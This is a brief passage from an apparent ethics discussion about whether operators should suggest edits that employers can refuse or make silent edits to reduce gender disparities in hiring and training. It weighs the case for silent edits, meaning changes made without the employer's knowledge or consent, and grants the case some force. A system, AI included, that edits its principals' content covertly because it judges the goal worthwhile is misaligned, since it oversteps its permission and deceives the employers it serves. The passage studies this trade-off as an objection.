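The objection still has some force for outcomes that are very hard to measure, such as hires or slow changes in who trains for an occupation. Smaller operators may never have evidence about these outcomes. They would have to keep suggesting edits that employers can refuse, and if silent edits would have helped some women, those women would miss out.
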